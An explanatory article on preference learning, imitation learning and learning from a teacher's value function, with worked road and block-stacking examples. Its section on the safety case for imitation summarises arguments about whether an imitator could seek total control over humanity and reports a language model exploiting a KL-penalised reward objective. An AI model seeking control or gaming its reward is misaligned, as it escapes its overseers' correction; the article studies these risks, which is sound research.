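# Learning from a Teacher's Preferences Instead of the Teacher's Actions or Value Function

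## The learner, the teacher and three kinds of supervision

In learning from preferences, an artificial agent is trained by a teacher, usually a person but sometimes another program, who compares two actions or two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. The agent works out from many such answers how it should behave. In imitation learning, the teacher instead shows what it would do and the agent copies it. In a third, less familiar method, the teacher scores every available action by how good it expects the results to be. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT have used preferences, but the method developed in research on games and robots, and most of the theory still uses the vocabulary of that research.

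Papers variously call the teacher an expert, a demonstrator or an overseer. A *rater* is a human teacher who only judges behaviour and does not perform the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares a rater to a sports coach, who typically cannot play at the athlete's level but whose comments often help the athlete.

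### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which includes everything about the situation that matters to the decision, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard or the latest image from a car's camera. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent may also receive a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

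A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. In symbols it is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s; a policy without any randomness puts all the probability on one action. An agent that follows a policy for a while leaves behind a *trajectory*, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and a short stretch of a trajectory is a *segment*. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

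G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, except when γ = 1, where all rewards count in full. In chess the only nonzero reward comes with the last move, so with γ = 1 the return of a game is its result.

Since chance enters, what matters for a decision is the expected return, the average over everything that might happen. Three quantities express it, here for an agent with policy π:

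V(s) = the expected return from state s when the agent follows π

Q(s, a) = the expected return from state s when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the state value and Q is the action value. A is the *advantage*, the gain from taking a particular action over what the policy would do on average in that state. Some papers use costs instead of rewards, in which case Q is called the "cost-to-go" and lower is better. "Value" here means expected return, not moral value. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models with human feedback, notes that papers in that field use the word in both senses and do not always distinguish them.

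Q is always defined for a particular policy. The same action in the same state can have a high Q for a steady driver and a very low one for a clumsy driver, because Q depends on everything the driver does afterwards. The teacher's Q is therefore the expected return of taking an action now and letting the teacher choose every action after that.

### The fork in the road

Suppose that a car reaches a fork on a mountain road. A narrow lane runs close to a drop and is the shorter way. A wide lane goes round and takes a little longer. The car can also go over the edge. The teacher is a good driver, and its Q in this state is 10 for the narrow lane, 9 for the wide lane and −100 for going over the edge. If the teacher always takes the narrow lane here, its state value is 10 as well, and the three advantages are 0, −1 and −110. (The best action has an advantage of zero, not a positive one, because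 it is what this teacher does already.)

| Signal | What the learner receives at the fork | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Action label | "narrow" | any view of the wide lane or the edge |
| Values | narrow 10, wide 9, edge −100 | nothing about the teacher's Q here |
| Preferences | narrow over wide, wide over edge | the size of either gap |

All three signals come from the same three numbers. The label names the action with the largest number, and the order ranks the actions without keeping the numbers. The numbers determine the order, and the order determines the best action, but neither step can be reversed. The label "narrow" doesn't show whether the wide lane or the edge comes second, and the order narrow, wide, edge would be the same if the numbers were 10, 9 and 8. The label matches the top of the order only because this teacher acts on its own estimates. A teacher that habitually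 took the wide lane would supply the label "wide" even though its Q still ranked the narrow lane first.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) build their theory in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* on this connection. They assume that the teacher's preference between two actions depends on the difference between their Q values. This difference is 1 for narrow against wide and 109 for wide against edge. The learner sees only the teacher's answer, which is sometimes wrong. They contrast this with AggreVaTe, an imitation algorithm that learns from action values. AggreVaTe needs both the teacher's actions and a reward signal, which they call a much stronger form of feedback.

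A teacher rarely ranks all the actions at once. In the set-up of Sekhari and colleagues, the learner picks two actions and asks the teacher to compare them. The three actions at the fork make three pairs, but two well-chosen questions are enough if the answers are reliable and the teacher is consistent, since narrow over wide and wide over edge together imply narrow over edge. This consistency, called transitivity, is an assumption that a real teacher may not satisfy. The teacher also need not answer every question. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, the teacher can call two segments equally good or declare them incomparable, in which case the learner discards the question.

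### Why an order lies between a label and a number

In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) proposed learning an order over the actions as a reasonable compromise between two extremes in reinforcement learning. Some methods learned a numerical utility for every action. Fürnkranz and colleagues thought this needlessly complex, because an agent can choose the best action without knowing exactly how good it is. Other methods learned to predict only the best action in each state. They thought this provided too little information, because it doesn't suggest an alternative action and gives the learner no basis for exploring sensibly.

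At the fork, the learner doesn't need the figure 10 to drive well; it only needs to know that the narrow lane comes first. If a rockfall closes the narrow lane, a learner that knows the order takes the wide lane, but one that has only the label "narrow" has no guidance left. The argument that the learner doesn't need the numbers applies only to choosing an action in a state where it has the right order. The numbers may still be useful for other things, such as deciding which mistakes to work hardest at avoiding.

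Someone also has to choose the numerical rewards. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a study of medical treatment whose designers gave a patient's death a reward of −60. Nobody could defend −60 against −50 or −600, yet a learner that maximises expected return will trade that figure off against everything else in the problem. The −100 at the fork has the same problem. A doctor's judgement that a patient's survival is better than the patient's death is much easier to defend.

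The main illustration is chess. Researchers who trained chess evaluation functions by reinforcement learning had previously relied on games the program played against itself, and had ignored databases of games annotated by strong players. Annotators mark moves with a small set of symbols, including "??" for a blunder, "?" for a bad move, "?!" for a dubious one and "!!" for an excellent one. In the game the paper reproduces, Black's thirteenth move, a pawn to g6, gets a "?". The annotator lists two alternatives. A pawn move to a5 gets "?!" because it is somewhat better, though White still has the upper hand. A capture on c2 gets "??" because it leads to a clearly lost position. The annotator has ranked the three moves without giving any of them a number, so the symbols don't show what percentage of games Black would win after each.

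Annotators also mark positions, on a scale from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. A good move doesn't always lead to a good position. An excellent move may be the only one that avoids defeat and still leave the player in a poor position, and a bad move may miss an immediate mate but leave the player comfortably ahead. This is close to the difference between advantage and state value, because annotators grade a move against the player's other options and a position by how well the player now stands.

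Chess symbols carry slightly more information than an order, since "??" marks a move as bad in itself and not just worse than another. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that one can always turn such grades into comparisons, but cannot recover the grades from comparisons alone. The chess example was an illustration rather than a result. Work on training a player from annotated games was still under way in 2012, held up because the existing annotations covered fixed positions, while the algorithm needed new comparisons as its policy changed.

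Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether information about the lower-ranked actions helps a learner. In the first of their two case studies, it improved the resulting policies, which is evidence that a ranking contains useful information that a single label lacks. The preferences in that study came from simulated runs with numerical rewards rather than from human judgments, so it didn't test whether people can supply rankings easily.

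### What the teacher gives and what the learner builds

Fürnkranz and colleagues were describing what the learner learns (a utility function, a single best action or an ordering), whereas the table above shows what the teacher transmits. People often confuse the two, partly because "value function" can refer to either. A teacher's value function can be the training signal, but Q-learning, a standard algorithm, builds a value function from rewards without a teacher.

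Zhang and colleagues describe two main ways a learner can use action labels. In behavioural cloning, it fits a policy directly, using ordinary supervised learning to map states to actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, it looks for a reward function under which the teacher's actions are best, then trains a policy on it.

Comparisons give a similar choice, and Wirth and colleagues sort the field by it:

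- The learner can go straight to a policy. One early method keeps a probability distribution over policies and shifts it towards those whose trajectories resemble the ones that the teacher preferred.
- It can learn a preference model, which predicts the teacher's answer for pairs it has not asked about. Fürnkranz and colleagues train one classifier for each pair of actions and let the classifiers vote. At the fork there would be three; the narrow lane would collect two votes, the wide lane one and the edge none.
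- It can learn a numerical score that reproduces the teacher's answers. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would fit the order at the fork perfectly well, and so would 10, 9 and −100.

Recent work usually calls such a score a *reward model*. Wirth and colleagues prefer "utility function", to distinguish it from any true reward the teacher may have in mind. They say the score doesn't have to match that reward, as long as the same policy is best under both. A learner can therefore have numerical scores even though its teacher never gave any, and it would be a mistake to treat those scores as the teacher's.

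Labels and comparisons also overlap. Wirth and colleagues observe that a demonstration implies a preference for what the teacher did over everything it did not do. At the fork, the label "narrow" implies a preference for narrow over wide and for narrow over edge, but gives no comparison of wide with edge. A bigger practical difference is who produces the behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, all the trajectories come from the teacher, and Wirth and colleagues conclude that the learner cannot improve on them because it has no way to get feedback on anything new. A preference learner can get that feedback because it drives for itself and asks the teacher about the result.

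### From 2011 to language models

Researchers used preferences to supplement other signals before they tried them as the main signal. In 2005 Maclin and colleagues let users advise a reinforcement learner that one action was better than another, but users also had to give a number, the minimum gap between the two actions' Q values. In 2011 two papers at a European machine learning conference in Athens used comparisons as the main signal. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a teacher compare demonstrations of different policies and used the comparisons to learn a ranking of the policies. Cheng, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and Park learned to rank the actions in each state, and their paper was the preliminary version of the 2012 article with the chess example. Related work on "dueling bandits", one-step problems in which the learner tries two options and is told only which did better, started at about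 the same time and supplied much of the mathematics.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) extended preference learning to large neural networks, using raters who compared pairs of trajectory segments. Part of the motive was that imitation does not directly apply to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) developed the method into a general research programme for making agents act as their users intend. It divided the problem into learning a reward function from user feedback and training a policy on that function.

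Stiennon and colleagues applied human feedback to language models in 2020, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Sekhari and colleagues say InstructGPT used only around 30,000 items of human feedback, far less than the internet-scale text used to pre-train the model, and take this as a sign that human judgement is expensive to collect. The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, though early papers also used "from human preferences".

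It is hard to quantify how much language model training in 2026 relies on comparisons. Lambert places human preferences at the centre of RLHF, both as what developers try to model and as the source of their data, but he doesn't estimate what share of models or training effort depends on them. His example suggests that comparisons matter most for outputs with no right answer. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites the reader to say which poem is better. An answer about who is president of the United States can be checked, but a reader's preference is about the only signal of which poem is better.

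## Learning from the teacher's actions

Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to recordings of the teacher, is the simplest way to use action labels. The learner needs no reward and no trial and error. A language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of human text does much the same thing.

### How small errors compound

A driver's actions determine what the driver sees next, whereas a program learning to sort photographs sees the same photographs whatever it answers. On the mountain road, the teacher always takes the narrow lane, so the recordings contain no states from the wide lane. A clone that copies the teacher correctly on 99 runs out of 100 will take the wide lane on the other run, with no examples of how to drive there. This makes a second mistake more likely, which may take it to states even less like those in the recordings.

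Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose that the task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that J is a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks the wrong action in a state from the teacher's own trajectories. Then

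J(clone) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and another because each step that remains afterwards may go wrong too. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound on the extra cost is 10, and doubling the length of the task raises it to 40. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the extra cost would be at most Tε, which is 0.1 for the shorter task and 0.2 for the longer one.

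The bound is tight because on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. One example is a sequence predictor that trains with the correct previous output as its input but has to use its own previous output after training.

### Asking for labels where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The learner trains on recordings of the teacher, as in behavioural cloning.
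2. The learner performs the task itself, and the recorder stores the states it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner retrains on all the labels collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever round's policy does best in validation. The teacher can take over some of the driving in the early rounds, because a poor first policy might otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach. On the mountain road, the first clone strays into the wide lane, the teacher labels the states the clone reaches there, and the next clone can drive in both lanes.

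The guarantee becomes, up to a constant,

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To see where this comes from, imagine that the learner drives for the first few steps and the teacher drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the two disagree at that step, which happens with average probability ε, and it then adds at most u. Moving it all the way from the start to the end takes T such changes. With u = 2 and the earlier numbers, the extra cost is at most 0.2 instead of 10.

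DAgger therefore helps most when the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one bad action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and the advantage over cloning disappears. At the fork, u is the difference between two of the teacher's Q values, which is 1 for the wide lane and 110 for the edge. The bound has to use 110, since no driver can rescue a car that has already gone over. The learner can't tell from the labels that one mistake is 110 times as bad as the other, so AggreVaTe uses the teacher's values instead.

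Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the teacher. DAgger did better than earlier methods on both.

For years these bounds were the usual explanation of why cloning is inferior. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the gap is smaller than researchers had thought. It studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the teacher's action. If the teacher never randomises and the learner uses one set of parameters for all time steps, the amount by which the learner does worse than the teacher grows only in proportion to T. The proof bounds the chance that a whole trajectory departs from the teacher's, whereas the older argument bounds the error at a single step and scales it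 up to the whole trajectory. Without further assumptions about the policies, no method that queries the teacher during training can improve on this.

In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's relative performance did not get worse as tasks got longer. But their main results assume that the learner can represent the teacher's policy exactly, and quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the teacher randomises. They also accept that querying the teacher probably helps in practice, for reasons current theory is too coarse to explain.

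### A robot that cannot copy its teacher

DAgger's guarantee, too, is useful only if some policy available to the learner makes ε small. Often no such policy exists, because the learner's body or abilities differ from the teacher's. Paul Christiano gives an example in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. A human teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can succeed only by taking 10 seconds, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does.

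Anyone watching would want the robot to stack slowly. To see what an imitation objective favours, let q be the probability that the robot stacks the blocks slowly and successfully, and 1 − q the probability that it fails. A common measure of the distance between two distributions is the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), the average under P of ln(P/Q). Here it is

KL(robot‖human) = q ln(q/0) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.05)

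The zero appears because the human never stacks slowly. If the robot always fails, the first term vanishes and the divergence is ln 20, about 3.0. If it ever succeeds, the divergence is infinite. Even if the human stacked slowly once in a million trials, which would make the divergence finite, a robot that succeeded 95% of the time would still score about 13.

| Robot | Chance of doing the same as the human on a trial | KL(robot‖human) | Total variation distance |
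|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Succeeds slowly 95% of the time | 0.25% | infinite | 0.95 |
| Always succeeds slowly | 0% | infinite | 1 |

Ordinary cloning uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(human‖robot), and gives the same result. It trains the robot to make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. The robot can't reproduce the fast successes in 95% of the recordings, so it can only match the collapses in the other 5%, and it does that best by failing every time.

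Christiano adds that always failing makes the robot hardest to tell from the human. The last column suggests a slightly weaker claim. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it determines how often the best possible guesser can identify the robot from one trial. By that measure, the robot that always fails only ties with the one that succeeds 95% of the time. None of the three measures favours a robot that succeeds. More labels wouldn't help, because the human never shows the wanted behaviour. But a rater who saw a slow tower next to a collapsed one could easily say which was better.

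### Inferring what the teacher wants

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty. From recordings that nearly always end in a tower, a learner might infer that the teacher wants a standing tower, and the robot could then find its own slow way to build it. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, also on Arbital, Christiano calls this "liberal" copying. A "conservative" learner tries to do at least as well as the teacher according to every preference function in some large class, which forces it to stay close to what the teacher did. He works with the conservative version because he doesn't trust inferred values as a measure of behaviour very unlike the teacher's.

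The mistrust is justified. Suppose the teacher always quickly builds a tower that is both tall and stable. The recordings don't show how much height the teacher would give up for stability, or how long it would wait for either. The robot has to make these trade-offs because it can't achieve height, stability and speed all at once. Similarly, a teacher at the fork who takes the narrow lane every day might value the wide lane at 9, 9.99 or −100.

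A teacher who makes mistakes reveals more about their preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from someone still learning a task, such as a viewer finding out which films they like. The answer depends on how that person learns.

They first assume only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last, but can't in general find anything more. To prove this, they consider a person who takes the same action every time. The behaviour is the same whether that action is worth 1 and all the others 0, or all the actions are worth the same. So any estimate of the rewards must be wrong in at least one of these cases, however long the observer watches.

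The second assumption is that the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably they pick the better action, and that their estimates of Q approach the true values. Now the frequencies reveal the gaps:

Q(a) − Q(b) = (1/β) ln(frequency of a / frequency of b)

At the fork with β = 1, such a driver takes the narrow lane 73% of the time and the wide lane 27%. The ratio is about 2.7 and its logarithm is 1, so the observer recovers the gap between 10 and 9. But the same driver would go over the edge only about once in 10⁴⁸ visits, so even with this favourable teacher, the observer can hardly measure how bad that outcome is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' error bound applies only once every action has occurred, and it gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer. The observer also needs to know β, because a reliable driver with small gaps behaves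 like an unreliable one with large gaps.

### The case for copying

The main attraction of imitation is safety. Christiano writes that a perfect copy "never does anything you wouldn't do." It won't devise a plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. This argument is unusually simple, but Christiano thinks the block-stacking case undermines it for real systems, because an imperfect copy's behavior depends on how it approximates an objective it cannot meet.

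Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the assurance for advanced imitators. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, whereas a highly capable imitator should imitate well. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because nobody has had the opportunity to take total control, so there are no recordings of what people do when they can. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise.

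Cohen and Hutter spend most of the article answering six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One of them, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that very good prediction needs a goal-directed subroutine to decide what to think about, and that this subroutine would see that control over humanity would help it predict. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have only ever affected a computation inside a machine. They argue that the simplest model of those choices' consequences includes only that computation, so the subroutine would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. Their reply relies on Occam's razor and on computers working as designed, and they have not tested it by experiment.

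The defence covers pure imitation, but developers of language models usually then train the imitator for reward, with a KL penalty to keep it close to its original behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty may not be enough. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful Bayesian imitator has to give some probability to actions that the teacher would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely while adding little to the KL penalty. When they trained a language model this way, it exploited this weakness, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

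They would prefer an imitator that asks the teacher for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and queries the teacher with the leftover probability. The queries soon become rare. Like DAgger, it asks about the situations that the learner meets. The exact algorithm requires too much computation to run, and when the 2024 paper appeared, nobody had a good enough approximation to test the proposal.

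Imitation may also limit what the learner can do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it imitates, which would be reassuring but would also make it less useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues instead that an imitator might outperform every human even if each of its steps looked human. Language models imitate almost everyone who has written anything, not one person, and they can use fast search, write their own tools and run as millions of copies that exchange information far faster than people can.

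### Meeting halfway

If the robot can't copy the human, perhaps the human can do the task in a way the robot can copy. In another Arbital essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes this as a game between a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who made which attempt. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task.

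In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon notice that the fast towers are Hugh's and the collapsing ones are Arthur's. Hugh would then slow down to look more like Arthur. This would give Arthur, the robot, a slow but successful attempt to imitate, so it could learn something that no recording of normal stacking would have taught it. Arthur only tries to look like Hugh and never searches for whatever produces the best result in the world, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely.

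The method can teach Arthur only behaviour that he and Hugh can both produce, similar enough that Eva can't tell them apart. This may be less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no common way to move. Eva has to be good enough to recognise success, and Hugh has to understand her judgments well enough to know what would fool her. Christiano suggests that Hugh might need explanations from Eva or help from other AI systems, and is unsure how often extending the method beyond human ability would work. The procedure also takes a lot of human labour. Giving preferences requires much less of the teacher, who only has to recognise the better tower, not learn to build like a robot.

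### On-policy distillation

Labour is a smaller obstacle when the teacher is itself a program. In on-policy distillation, a method that became common in language model training in 2025 and 2026, a smaller "student" model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Kevin Lu, names DAgger as an inspiration. As in DAgger, the student produces the states and the teacher comments on them. The score for each token is

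ln(teacher's probability of the token) − ln(student's probability of the token)

A token to which the teacher gives probability 0.6 and the student 0.3 scores about +0.7. One to which the teacher gives 0.01 and the student 0.5 scores about −3.9. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Papers such as *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) call this score an "advantage", but unlike the advantage defined earlier, it measures how readily the teacher would have written the token rather than how good the result would be. The method therefore belongs with action labels, although it gives much more detail than a single label.

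On-policy distillation is attractive because it can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a maths problem usually gives the model one score for the whole answer, while distillation gives it a score for every token. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, in which reinforcement learning brought a small model to 67.6% on a set of competition problems after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. These figures leave out the compute used to create the teacher. Fu, Huang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among other models whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation or closely related methods.

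Averaged over the student's answers, the score is minus KL(student‖teacher), the same direction of divergence as in the block-stacking table. Thinking Machines Lab calls this objective "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. That holds when the student can get the divergence close to zero. The robot's divergence could go no lower than 3.0, which it reached by always failing. Language models mostly avoid this problem because student and teacher produce the same kind of text. However, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the method works only if the two models have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student, even when the teacher has a higher test score.

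Other work has examined the signal itself. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of a paper on the method's failures, describes the token-by-token estimate as surprisingly brittle over long tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) describes comparing the student and teacher on several of the student's most likely tokens instead of only the one it wrote. This makes the estimate less noisy but ignores unlikely tokens. The open problems listed in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) still include adapting the supervision as the student changes.

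An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows how agreement with the teacher can differ from the quality of the result. A question asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treats it as arithmetic and gives a wrong number, while the teacher model takes into account that the ice will melt. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but they barely penalise the wrong final answer, because the teacher also assigns that answer a high probability after the same reasoning.

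## Learning from the teacher's value function

A learner that copied its teacher perfectly would never need to know how bad a mistake is. Most learners can't copy perfectly, so their training determines which mistakes they make.

Suppose the learner can choose between only two policies at the fork. One takes the wide lane by mistake on 10 runs out of 100, and the other goes over the edge on 1 run out of 100. A method that minimises the number of disagreements with the teacher picks the second. The first is better according to the teacher's values, because it loses an average of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per run, while the second loses 0.01 × 110 = 1.1.

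Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a worse case. A learner near the edge of a cliff drives straight off it. From then on the teacher is easy to imitate, because the teacher would also keep going straight in a falling car. A learner that stays on the road for 100 steps might steer differently from the teacher at 5 of them, whereas one that drives off at the first step disagrees only once. DAgger treats all disagreements alike, so it may learn to drive off the cliff. Its guarantee still holds, but is of little use when one mistake can do this much harm. Ross and Bagnell suggest that even a crude estimate of how much harm each action does could improve the learner's policy.

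### How AggreVaTe measures costs

Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (short for Aggregate Values to Imitate), replaces DAgger's action labels with measured costs. Each round works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a random time t, and the learner performs the task until then. In the first round the teacher usually does this part.
2. At time t, the algorithm tries some action, which may be a random one.
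3. The teacher takes over and carries on to the end of the task. The total cost from time t onwards is an estimate of the teacher's cost-to-go for that action.
4. The algorithm stores the state, the time, the action and the cost, and repeats steps 1 to 3 until it has enough examples.
5. It trains a new policy on the examples from every round so far, and the next round begins with that policy.

As in DAgger, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Across the runs at the fork, trying the wide lane costs 1 more on average than trying the narrow lane, and trying the edge costs 110 more.

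Step 5 uses a cost-sensitive classifier, which is trained to minimize the total cost of its choices rather than the number of wrong ones. Each run tests only one action, so the costs of the other actions in that state are missing. A simple solution is to fit a function that predicts the cost from the state, time and action, and then choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. This function is a learned approximation of the teacher's value function.

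### What the theorem guarantees

As before, J is a policy's expected total cost over T steps. After N rounds, and assuming unlimited data in each round, Ross and Bagnell's main theorem states that

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O(Q_max T log T / (αN))

The term ε_class measures the limits of the learner's set of available policies. It is the average, over the states that training reaches, of the difference between the teacher's cost-to-go for the best available policy's action and the lowest cost-to-go of any action. It is zero if some available policy always picks the action with the lowest cost-to-go under the teacher's values.

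The term ε_regret is the algorithmic regret, averaged over rounds. It measures how much worse the policies chosen during training did than the best single policy would have done on the same data. With a "no-regret" learning algorithm, this term shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The last term is the price of letting the teacher do some of the driving in step 1. Q_max is the largest possible cost-to-go, and α measures how quickly the teacher's share shrinks. This term also vanishes as N grows, which leaves

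J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T ε_class

DAgger's bound treats every mistake as if it were as bad as the worst one, while the new bound weights each mistake by the extra cost it causes. Suppose the policy that wrongly takes the wide lane on 10 runs out of 100 makes no other mistakes. DAgger's bound on its extra cost is 110 × 0.1 = 11, while the new bound is 0.1, which equals the policy's actual extra cost. Sekhari and colleagues later reached similar guarantees using only comparisons between actions.

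The learner can also do better than the teacher, although the theorem doesn't quite say so. As Ross and Bagnell define it, ε_class is never negative, because no action can be cheaper than the cheapest one. But their proof starts from an exact equation, in which Q and V are the teacher's costs:

J(learner) − J(teacher) = the sum over all steps of the average of Q(s, learner's action) − V(s)

The average is over the states the learner visits. A term is negative whenever the learner chooses an action with a lower cost than what the teacher usually does there. If the teacher takes the wide lane out of habit, a learner that takes the narrow lane and otherwise drives like the teacher has a cost 1 lower than the teacher's.

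Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, define ε_class relative to the teacher's own actions, so in their version it can be negative. They compare the whole procedure to one step of policy iteration, a standard method that improves a policy by choosing the best action according to the policy's current values. The procedure therefore finds improvements that would help even if the teacher took over immediately afterwards. It can miss an improvement that requires two changes to the policy when neither helps alone.

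In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to neural networks and tested it on controlling simulated robots and parsing sentences. They report that the learner could match its teacher and could outperform a suboptimal one. They also constructed a problem in which learning from the teacher's values needs exponentially less data than any reinforcement learning algorithm that starts without them.

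### A road that only the teacher can drive

The teacher's values are calculated as if the teacher will take every later action, which can mislead a learner that can't do what the teacher does. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same destination. The short one is very narrow, with cliffs on either side, and the long one is safe. The teacher takes the short road. None of the learner's available policies can drive it without falling, but some can drive the long road perfectly well.

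AggreVaTe fails to find them. At the fork, the teacher's values are 10 for the narrow lane and 9 for the wide one, so the learner heads for the narrow lane. It eventually reaches a bend where it can't do what the teacher would do, and it falls. The theorem still holds, but ε_class is large because no available policy can choose the actions the teacher values highly in the narrow lane. Measuring the teacher's values more accurately wouldn't help, since 10 is already correct for the teacher. A ranking based on the same values would also send the learner to the narrow lane.

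Cheng and Boots give a small numerical example with a similar cause. The learner chooses one number, x, and uses it as its action twice. The first action has no cost and leads to the state 10x. The second action's cost is the square of its distance from that state, so the total cost is (10x − x)² = 81x², which is lowest at x = 0. The teacher always chooses an action equal to the current state, so it would incur no cost after any first action. Its values therefore don't penalize a large first action. They only favor matching the second state, which is ten times the learner's previous x. Starting from x = 1, AggreVaTe chooses 10, then 55, then 220, so the best policy it tries is its first.

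One remedy is to measure what happens when the learner finishes the task. Ross and Bagnell propose a variant in which training starts from states that the teacher visits, the algorithm tries an action, and the learner continues from there. The narrow lane now gets a bad score, which is correct for this learner. But the guarantee is useful only if a good policy for the learner visits nearly the same states as the teacher. That condition fails if the teacher always takes the short road, because the learner would do better on the long road, which the teacher never visits.

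SEARN, an earlier algorithm for tasks such as parsing, also records the cost of letting the current learner finish. Its users usually took a shortcut and recorded the teacher's cost-to-go instead, and Ross and Bagnell's analysis helps explain why that worked.

### Where the numbers come from

AggreVaTe doesn't require the teacher to know its own values, because the algorithm measures them. Each measurement may take a whole run of the task, with the teacher in control for much of it. DAgger can collect a label at every step, so a 100-step run that provides 100 labels for DAgger may provide only one measured value for AggreVaTe. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with labels first and using the measured values only to refine the result. Some of the most useful measurements are also the least practical, since a real car would have to go over the edge to measure the value of doing so.

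These problems are smaller when the teacher is a program. In parsing, where the correct answer is known during training, a program can often calculate the cost-to-go quickly. Sun and colleagues also mention planning programs that are too slow to use after training.

All of this assumes there is a cost to measure. When people have to choose the costs, as in the study that scored a patient's death at −60, the result can depend heavily on their choices. *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) used Q-learning to find individual treatment plans. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, its reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores to combine tumour size, wellness and death, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results.

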